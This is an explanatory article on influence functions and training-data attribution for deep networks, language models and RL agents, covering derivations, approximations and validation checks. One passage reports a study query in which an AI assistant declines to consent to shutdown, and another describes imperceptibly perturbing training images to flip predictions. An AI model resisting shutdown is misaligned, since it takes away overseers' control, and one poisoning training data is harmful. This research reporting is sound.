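# Influence functions and training-point scores for deep networks and reinforcement learning agents

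## What a training-point score measures and how it is checked

Training data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behavior. For example, if a neural network classifies a photograph as a fish, we might ask which training images led it to do so. Each training image gets a training-point score, a number meant to measure how much that image contributed to the classification.

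*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measures how much individual training images helped or hurt two classifiers' predictions on a test photo of a fish. Both classifiers had learned from the same 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, set up here to compare images roughly pixel by pixel. The other was Inception, a deep network already trained on a large image collection, with only its last layer retrained. Both classified the test photo correctly. For the support vector machine, unsurprisingly, fish images close to the test photo in pixels mostly helped, dog images close to it mostly hurt, and images far from it hardly mattered. For Inception, some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

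A training point's contribution to a model is different from its resemblance to the example being explained. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines similar examples as the training items closest to the one under study, and influential examples as those with the highest impact on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts attribution scores with tools that search a training corpus for passages a language model has reproduced word for word. In its example, a model translates a few English sentences about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and the scores identify a bilingual text about a pop singer's career, which a search for matching words would not have found.

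### The leave-one-out effect

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss on a handful of examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The program then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Every example affects parameters that thousands of other examples also affect, and the finished network contains no record of which example caused which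 change.

Scoring a training example requires first choosing a target function $f(\theta)$, which turns the trained parameters into the one number to be explained, such as the loss on the fish photo or the margin by which "fish" beats "dog". *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) calls this function the model output function, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) calls it the measurement. Each score applies to one training example and one target, so a training image that helps the model on one photo may hurt it on another.

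The most direct definition of contribution is the leave-one-out effect. Take the example out, train again, and see how the target moves. For a target that ought to be high, such as a margin,

$$\text{effect of } z_i = f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-i})$$

where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after training without $z_i$. For a loss, which ought to be low, the two terms change places. A positive score, throughout, means that training on the point helped the target: it lowered a loss, or raised a margin, a probability or a reward. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the same convention, and call helpful points proponents and harmful ones opponents. Plenty of formulas run the other way. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is the change in test loss as a training point gains weight, so a helpful point comes out negative until one flips the sign.

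Nobody computes leave-one-out effects for every example in a large dataset. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and would need 50,000 retrainings. Even that many would be too few, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Bae and colleagues therefore define an expected leave-one-out effect, which compares the target's average over many runs with the example to its average over many runs without it. Most methods in the field exist to avoid this computation. The influence function, the best known of them, estimates the effect from derivatives at the trained parameters, without retraining.

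### One score, several jobs

Training-point scores can help explain a single prediction, and such explanations can also help with debugging. Koh and Liang tested this with the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, training a simple model to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's learned weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than "child". It was much easier to find from the scores. For one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted had pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth had pushed it the right way.

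Finding mislabelled data doesn't require a separate test case. The score measures how much higher the model's loss on a training email would be if it had never trained on that email. A model tends to fit a mislabelled email only if it has trained on it, because the label contradicts those of similar emails. A high score is therefore a reason to check the label.

Other people want to value data, perhaps to pay those who supplied it. The usual ideal is the Shapley value, which averages what an example adds to each possible set of the other examples. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, states that computing this exactly takes $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples. With fifty examples, that is more than a quadrillion runs. Choosing data for the next model requires only a ranking good enough to pick a large batch from.

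A score that serves one of these purposes can fail at another. The email score just described contains nothing about the fish photo. Similarity between the network's internal representations of two images takes little compute, but as Bae and colleagues point out, it cannot show that a training point is harmful, so it could not have identified the three readmitted children. Their other example is TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients from checkpoints saved during training. TracIn has worked well for finding mislabelled examples and selecting data for fine-tuning, but it is unclear how its scores relate to the results of retraining. On networks trained close to convergence, Bae and colleagues found that it predicted those results less well than influence functions did. They are also unsure whether predicting retraining results better would make a method better at those practical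 tasks.

### Checking scores against retraining

The easiest check is to look at the top-ranked images and judge whether they seem sensible, but Park and colleagues call this subjective and unreliable. For example, a person would probably have marked the helpful dogs as mistakes.

An alternative is to retrain without a few chosen points and correlate the measured effects with the scores. Koh and Liang did this first with logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, on images of handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network and got a correlation of 0.86. This well-known figure should be read with some care, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the comparison covered only the 100 points with the largest scores. They also dropped each point and continued training from the finished parameters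 for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues object that this procedure may pick up the effect of the extra steps, especially if the network has not converged, which was the case for Koh and Liang's network.

Removing one example out of thousands usually changes a model very little, and two models retrained from scratch on identical data may differ by far more because of randomness in training. One remedy is to repeat the retraining many times. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out check on GPT-2 small, an early language model, fine-tuned on only 1,024 passages. The experimenters picked 50 passages at random before computing any scores, and repeated the check with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Within each seed, the models with and without a passage shared their starting parameters and, as far as possible, their data order,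 to reduce the differences due to chance. Measuring the 50 effects took 2,550 training runs.

Park and colleagues instead proposed changing a lot of the data at once, so that the effect is large enough to see. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) has become the standard check. Bae and colleagues use the following form.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, typically 100, each holding the same fraction of the data, often half.
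2. Train several networks on each subset with different random seeds, and average the target over them.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and again by measured value, with the target signed so that high is good, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.
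5. Repeat for many test examples, up to 2,000, and average. The same retrained networks serve for all of them.

Depending on the task, Bae and colleagues trained 5 to 100 networks per subset, or 500 to 10,000 networks in all. When they removed only one training example, the correlation fell sharply for every method they tested.

Chance still gets into the LDS with half the data gone. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much. They trained 40 networks on each of 300 half-size subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the variance between runs on one subset with the variance that came from changing the subset. For the median test image the first was 3.43 times the second. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a text classification task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles; both of those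 models start from pretrained parameters rather than random ones. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and $R$ the number of runs per subset, the noise shrinks the true correlation $\rho$ to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation behaves similarly. On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. On QNLI, it would score 0.98 with five runs. Comparing LDS values across datasets, or across papers that used different numbers of runs, is therefore risky. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training on each subset at least twice, estimating the noise from the spread of the results, and subtracting it. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

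A result can have narrow error bars and still be too low, because noise between runs lowers every repetition by about the same factor. *dattri* (2024), the paper for another attribution library, reports narrow error bars for most methods, both across five seeds for the model under study and across five fresh draws of subsets. These error bars don't rule out results that are too low.

If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the effects of images add up, the CIFAR-10 ratio implies that a typical image among the 50,000 shifts the target by about a two-hundredth of the ordinary spread between two runs. Some images matter much more, and pairing the runs as in *LoRIF* helps, but simply comparing one run with another would measure almost entirely chance. Barez and colleagues still list this variability between runs among the field's unsolved problems.

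The LDS has limits that more runs cannot remove. It uses ranks, so a method can get the size of every effect wrong and still score well. It also tests only sums of individual scores, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different relations between training sets and outcomes can yield the same individual scores. Suppose two images each have a Shapley value of 1. Each may contribute one unit, either alone may provide the full two units, or neither may have any effect without the other. Someone deciding whether to delete one of them would want to know which case holds, but the LDS uses only the individual scores, which are the same in all three.

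### Removing the top points and planting errors

Tests on random subsets also reveal little about the accuracy of the top of the ranking, which is the part most users read. A more direct check is to remove the highest-ranked points and retrain. Bae and colleagues took 100 test images that a network classified correctly under all five random seeds. For each image, they deleted the training points that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained three times, and recorded whether the network now misclassified the image. They repeated this with increasingly large deletions, which could take up to 1,800 training runs per method. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a similar check, the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction changes.

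The removal test can disagree with the LDS. On CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, did not have the best LDS, but it was the best at finding the training images whose removal changed predictions. Both results are valid because the LDS covers the whole ranking, while the removal test covers only the most helpful points and doesn't measure how well a method finds harmful ones. The removal test also records only whether a prediction flips, so a test image the network barely classified correctly counts as much as one it classified with high confidence.

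In the check that takes the least compute, the experimenter plants errors in the training data and tests whether the scores help find them. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of score and correcting wrong labels. This found the flipped emails faster than checking at random or starting with the emails the model fitted worst. The test is convenient because the experimenter already knows which labels were flipped, but random flips may be easier to spot than real annotators' mistakes, which tend to occur on ambiguous cases. Park and colleagues add that results on such tasks may depend too much on the details of the task to compare methods in general.

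When a model is too large to retrain hundreds of times, testing scores against planted answers may be the only way to check them. *Bergson* supplies a synthetic set of facts and tests whether a method can retrieve the training items that logically entail a given statement. This is a reasonable test, but the model may have learned a fact from a different item than the one that entails it.

### When the model is an agent

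Reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts, such as a program controlling a simulated robot. At each moment the agent is in a state, for instance the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. It takes an action, receives a reward, which is a number, and arrives in a new state. That single step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions from one attempt is a trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, and gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counted for less:

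$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to achieve a high expected return. A training-point score for an agent can use that expected return as its target function, or a narrower quantity, such as the probability of one action in one state.

An agent's training set depends on how the agent learns. Some agents learn from a fixed log of trajectories recorded earlier by other agents or people. For these, the leave-one-out effect is defined as before, by deleting a trajectory, retraining, and comparing the results. Other agents collect their own data, alternating between acting with the current policy and updating it. Deleting a transition then changes the agent and therefore the data it collects afterwards.

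The results of these checks become harder to match. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the effects of single transitions in this setting as extremely noisy, and uses a version of the LDS on two simulated walking robots. Each run removed one of 100 random sets of 4,096 samples, retrained the agent, and let the changed policy gather its own later data. Each removal was repeated 32 times to average out random variation, for a total of 3,200 runs with only two rounds of training each.

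## The influence function and how it is computed

The influence function is several decades older than deep learning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace it to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few unusual observations cannot badly distort. Koh and Liang also cite a related method from 1972, Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, and the work of Cook, who from 1977 used similar calculations to find the observations that most affected a fitted regression. These early problems were small enough to solve exactly. One that Cook and Weisberg analysed in 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. In 2017 Koh and Liang brought the idea to machine learning and showed how to compute it for models with far too many parameters for exact methods.

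### Deriving the formula

Leaving out a training example $z$ cuts its weight in the average loss from $1/n$ to zero. The influence function starts from a much smaller change. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss, give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and let the parameters settle at the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) \right\}$$

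At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$. The left side therefore stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Taking that derivative and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$$

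$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying through by its inverse gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The chain rule carries this over to any target function $f$:

$$\frac{d f(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

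This already has the right sign for a margin or a probability. For the loss on a test example, the minus sign drops out:

$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ is a prediction of the leave-one-out effect.

The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Barez and colleagues get the same formula from the implicit function theorem, which requires an invertible $H$. If the loss is perfectly flat in some direction, $H$ is not invertible and the parameters have no single new minimum to move to. Deep networks violate all of these conditions to some degree, and the next section describes the problems this causes.

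Read from right to left, the score begins with the training gradient $\nabla L(z)$, which measures how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to small changes in the trained parameters. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, and so a score near zero, however much it resembles the test case. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into an estimate of how the parameters would move if $z$ were given a different weight in training. For a gradient of a given size, the parameters move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other training examples, and they move much more in flat directions. The test gradient then determines how much that movement changes the target.

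Koh and Liang tested whether a simpler formula would work, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the part of the training gradient that depends on the training loss, many images that hardly mattered got large scores. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help a test 7 and every training 1 seemed to hurt it. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative. With the full formula, many of the training 7s were harmful. They looked so unlike the test digit that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

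### Ten numbers and their mean

Suppose the training data are ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 2. Each number's loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for a 10 is $\theta - x = 2 - 10 = -8$, so its influence on $\theta$ is $+8$. Removing one 10 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/10$, which gives a predicted change in $\theta$ of $-0.8$.

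The nine remaining numbers have a mean of $10/9 \approx 1.111$, so the true change is $-0.889$. The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature from all ten numbers, and removing one number removes a tenth of that curvature. Dividing $-0.8$ by 0.9 gives the exact answer. With ten thousand numbers, the error would shrink to about one part in ten thousand.

Now let the target be the loss on a new test number, also 10. Its gradient is $-8$, so each training 10 has a score of $(-8)(-8) = 64$. The predicted rise in test loss from removing one training 10 is $64/10 = 6.4$, and the true rise is 7.5. Each 0 has a gradient of $+2$ and a score of $-16$, so it is harmful to this target. The ten scores add up to zero, as they do whenever training has reached an exact minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. An example can therefore only be helpful relative to the others.

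### Avoiding the inverse

For a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ training points, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Even a small network with one million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each.

The score requires only the product of $H^{-1}$ with one vector, not $H^{-1}$ itself. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. An algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes $Hv$ for one training example in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient, without writing out $H$. The remaining step is to use products with $H$ to compute the product with $H^{-1}$.

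Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, recasts the inversion as a search for the lowest point of a bowl:

$$H^{-1}v = \arg\min_t \left\{ \tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t \right\}$$

Each step of the search needs one product $Ht$. An exact answer takes $p$ steps in principle, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that every step requires a pass over all $n$ training examples.

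Koh and Liang found a stochastic recursion faster. Later papers call it LiSSA. It starts from $h_0 = v$ and repeats

$$h_j = v + (I - H_j)\,h_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on a single randomly drawn training example. If the recursion settles at some $h$, then $h = v + h - Hh$, and so $Hh = v$, as required. With one parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. The curvature must not exceed 1, so one may have to scale the loss down first. Flat directions are slow: with a curvature of 0.001 it takes about 3,000 steps to come within 5% of the answer. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as a gradient.

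The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. One first computes $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$, which doesn't depend on any particular training example, and then takes the product of $s$ with each training gradient, so one solve per test example is enough for the whole training set. Retraining instead requires a new model for each removed example, but that model can be used for every test case. With $t$ steps of the recursion, averaged over $r$ repeats, scoring all $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations. This advantage disappears when every training example is its own test example, as in the search for mislabelled emails, because each one then needs its own solve.

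### How close the predictions came

Koh and Liang found the close match for logistic regression using a model with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They took one test digit that the model got wrong, computed the training images' scores with conjugate gradients, and retrained the model without each of the 500 highest-scoring images in turn. The stochastic recursion also did well with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, which used fewer random draws than there are training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

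This model meets the conditions of the derivation, so the match mainly confirms that the calculation is correct. The convolutional network of 2,616 parameters was a harder case because its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions. Koh and Liang made the Hessian invertible by adding damping, a small positive number on the diagonal, and used this damped Hessian to get the correlation of 0.86.

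A support vector machine violates a different condition because its loss has a corner. Away from the corner the second derivative is zero, so the formula does not account for how close a training point lies to the corner. Scores computed with the original loss greatly overestimated the effects of removing training points. When Koh and Liang kept the same trained model but computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with retraining was 0.95.

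They also differentiated the test loss with respect to the pixels of a training image, which shows how to alter the image to increase that loss the most. They tried this on 591 test photos of dogs and fish that the Inception network had classified correctly. For each photo, they altered one training image too slightly for a person to see and retrained the last layer, which flipped 335 of the predictions. Altering ten training images per photo flipped all but one. These derivatives can therefore guide real changes to a model, although retraining only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, the case where the theory works best.

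### Keeping the sharpest directions

Even the recursion is too slow for scoring millions of examples. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) instead computes a compact summary of the Hessian once and reuses it. The method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $H$. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions where the loss curves most sharply, so those directions soon dominate. The Arnoldi iteration, a procedure from 1951, keeps the successive vectors at right angles to one another and extracts the sharpest directions along with the curvature in each. The method then scores an example by projecting both gradients onto these directions, dividing by the curvatures, and taking the dot product.

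The method discards the flat directions, even though the inverse Hessian is largest there. Schioppa and colleagues explain that estimates of small curvatures are noisy and that dividing by them magnifies the noise. They also tried keeping the directions where the inverse is largest, and it worked less well.

Building the summary took 353 seconds for a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, 139 minutes for a translation model, and 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters, the largest tested. The translation model could then score 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour, so 100 million pairs of noisy web text would take about two days. Each pair was scored by its influence on its own loss, and a new model was trained on the tenth with the lowest scores. The new model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 17.8 for a model trained on all the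 pairs. But random projections of the gradients, which don't use the Hessian, reached 28.6, so most of the gain on this task evidently didn't depend on curvature.

### Factoring the curvature of each layer

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps all the directions and simplifies the matrix. It works with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature. The method relies on a fact about network layers. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights, and for one input the gradient with respect to those weights is the product of just two vectors, $a$ and the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers and, within each layer, treats $a$ and $g$ as independent:

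$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have two million. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so it is enough to invert the two small matrices once, and each new query then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

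EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that $A$ and $S$ define but re-measures the curvature along each one from the data. Damping then only requires adding the same small number to every curvature. However, EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. By Grosse and colleagues' formula, it stores three numbers per weight in a square layer and 5.25 per weight in a layer four times as wide on one side as on the other. The correction also requires a second pass over the training data, and it may not help enough to justify the extra computation and memory. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled comparison of these approximations, reports no clear improvement from the correction and uses plain K-FAC.

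### Language models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to compute scores for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier model, scored by Schioppa and colleagues, had 300 million. Computing the inverse was no longer the most computationally demanding step. A query still needed the gradient of every training sequence to be scored, and for a whole pretraining corpus, the text on which a language model first learns, that would take as much computation as the pretraining itself.

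They tried two ways around this. The first was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter removes the cases where a model draws on text with different wording. The second was to process many queries at once. Each query's gradient, after multiplication by the inverse, is a set of large matrices, and they found that compressing each matrix to rank 32 gave almost the same scores. Hundreds of compressed queries fit in memory together, so they could compute each training gradient once and use it for all of those queries. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences for most experiments, still only a fraction of the corpus.

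Retraining to check the scores was not feasible, so they were compared with the result of a modified training problem that holds the network near its current parameters and outputs. This is closer than retraining to what an influence function approximates in a deep network. EK-FAC agreed with that result about as well as the stochastic recursion did and took far less time over several queries. Plain products of gradients agreed with it less well. The comparison does not establish that the scores match real retraining.

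With that caveat, the most influential training sequences for larger models were generally related to the query by theme rather than wording. In one query, an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. The top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The top sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave.

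Influence was also concentrated, with the top 1% of sequences accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 across the eight queries plotted, so these replies do not seem to come from memorising a few texts.

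The strangest result is that a training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. If a prompt describes the first US president and the reply is his name, a passage that gives the name before the description would have almost no influence. Grosse and colleagues scored only pretrained models, so their results bear on what a model could produce before fine-tuning, not on why the finished assistant gave one reply rather than another.

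### Compressing the gradients

EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of queries. If many queries will arrive over time, computing the gradients once and storing them is better, but a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Random projection shrinks the gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which has far fewer rows than columns. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It also makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly.

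For a large layer, the random matrix becomes too large to be practical. A layer in GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, and projecting its gradient to 36,864 numbers would take a random matrix with 87 billion entries. Two methods, LoGRA and TrackStar, avoid this by projecting the gradient's input and output dimensions separately. One random matrix reduces the 768 inputs to 96, and another reduces the 3,072 outputs to 384. The result still has 36,864 numbers, but the two matrices together have only 1.25 million entries.

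*LoRIF* compresses the stored gradients further. It replaces each projected gradient matrix with the product of two thin matrices. In the extreme case these are two vectors, which reduces 36,864 stored numbers to 480. It keeps the curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most and uses the damping value for the rest, so unlike the Arnoldi method, it doesn't discard the flat directions. Both steps lose information, but they save space for a larger projection, which improves the scores more than using the same storage to keep each gradient exactly.

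The comparison in *LoRIF* uses GPT-2 small, 233,000 training passages and 487 queries. The last column is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Method | Stored data | Time for all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, large projection | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| *LoRIF*, most storage | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, medium projection | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
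| *LoRIF*, medium storage | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| Projected gradients, no curvature | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |

EK-FAC is still the most accurate method, but the wait is hundreds of times longer. The last row shows that without the inverse Hessian, projected gradients of the same size are nearly useless here. The opposite happened with the noisy translations, where the task was to find bad data rather than to predict the results of retraining.

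A more drastic shortcut is to use only part of the network. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) compresses gradients from the output layer alone, on the grounds that the useful signal is concentrated there. Older evidence conflicts with this. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread about evenly across layers, with the more abstract connections in the middle ones. When Schioppa and colleagues restricted their translation scores to the last three decoder layers, the average precision for finding corrupted sentence pairs fell from 54% to 29%.

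### Scale and cost in 2026

Influence scores have now been computed for models larger than the 52-billion-parameter model used by Grosse and colleagues, but the amount of data behind each result varies widely. *LoRIF* covers Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. Answering 1,000 queries takes between 4 and 14 minutes, with 334 to 1,335 GiB of stored gradients. Retraining such a large model hundreds of times is infeasible, so *LoRIF* uses a much weaker check. It trains the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measures the change in the model's probability for the reply. That probability rose by 0.39 percentage points at the larger setting, compared with 0.18 for LoGRA.

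*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library, has been run on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 graphics processors. It often keeps the vectors $a$ and $g$ for each token (a word or piece of a word) and computes products of gradients directly from them, without building the layer's gradient. This is more efficient for short texts and wide layers, while building the full matrix is more efficient for long texts, so the library estimates which method will be more efficient and uses that one. On average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library. However, each of these runs scored only 512 training sequences, so they measure speed and are not a search of the model's training data.

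Pretraining data are still difficult to handle because every method that stores gradients has to compute them once for the whole corpus. *LoRIF* leaves tests at that scale to future work. *STRIDE* (2026), which presents a competing method based on changes to subsets of the data, includes a comparison on language models pretrained from scratch. The largest had only 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens of training text, but running LoGRA to completion on it was not feasible, so the comparison gives an extrapolated running time instead.

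Scores that are practical to compute also don't always find the right document. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, EK-FAC ranked that document first for 70% of queries, and TRAK, Park and colleagues' random-projection method, did so for about 90%. When each fact appeared in fifty differently worded documents, EK-FAC's top fifty results included 45% of those documents, and TRAK's included less than 10%. Keyword search did well in both cases, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

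Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training gradient. With the usual loss, a token's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of that token, even when the token states the fact in question. They replaced the loss with the token's negative log-odds, whose gradient doesn't shrink this way, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

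## Why influence scores and retraining disagree in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Deep networks generally violate these assumptions. They can also violate a fourth assumption, that removing an example changes the parameters only slightly.

A network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data in many ways, so its loss has many minima. People also tend to stop training early, to save compute or to avoid overfitting. Most of the Hessian's curvatures lie close to zero, and some are negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined an image network whose most negative curvature was about −5. Making every curvature positive would take damping of more than 5, which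 is far larger than most of the curvatures themselves.

The influence formula can hold even when the loss has no single minimum. Schioppa and colleagues prove that if training has reached a point with zero gradient and an invertible Hessian, slightly reweighting an example creates a new zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula correctly gives the direction to it. However, a retrained network is not guaranteed to reach that point.

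### Tests on larger networks

Koh and Liang found good agreement between influence scores and retraining in a deep network, but they tested only one small network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether such results hold for other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough that the Hessian can be computed exactly. They trained the network for 60,000 steps and chose the test flower with the highest loss. Then, for each flower in the most influential sixth of the training set, they removed that flower and continued training from the finished parameters for 7,500 steps.

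In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers increased the curvature of the loss and also lowered the correlation, which had dropped considerably by eight layers. Estimating the inverse Hessian with a stochastic recursion did only slightly worse than computing it exactly, so the approximation was not the main problem in networks this small.

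On MNIST, for the test digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation fell from 0.87 for the small convolutional network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. For the highest-loss test image, the correlation was 0.69 for LeNet, an early convolutional network, and 0.36 for ResNet-50. For an image with median loss, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.09. Weight decay, which had helped a lot on Iris, seemed to lower the correlation for some of these networks. For ResNet-18, it was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without. Each figure is based on one test image and 40 training images, so some of these differences may be chance.

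The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photos. Basu and colleagues picked two test photos, removed each of the 50 most influential training photos in turn, and continued training for two passes through the data. Both correlations between the influence scores and the measured effects were below 0.15. But when they ran two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test photos fell by 0.679. The measured effects of removing a photo may therefore come mostly from the extra training, which would make the low correlations weak evidence against the scores.

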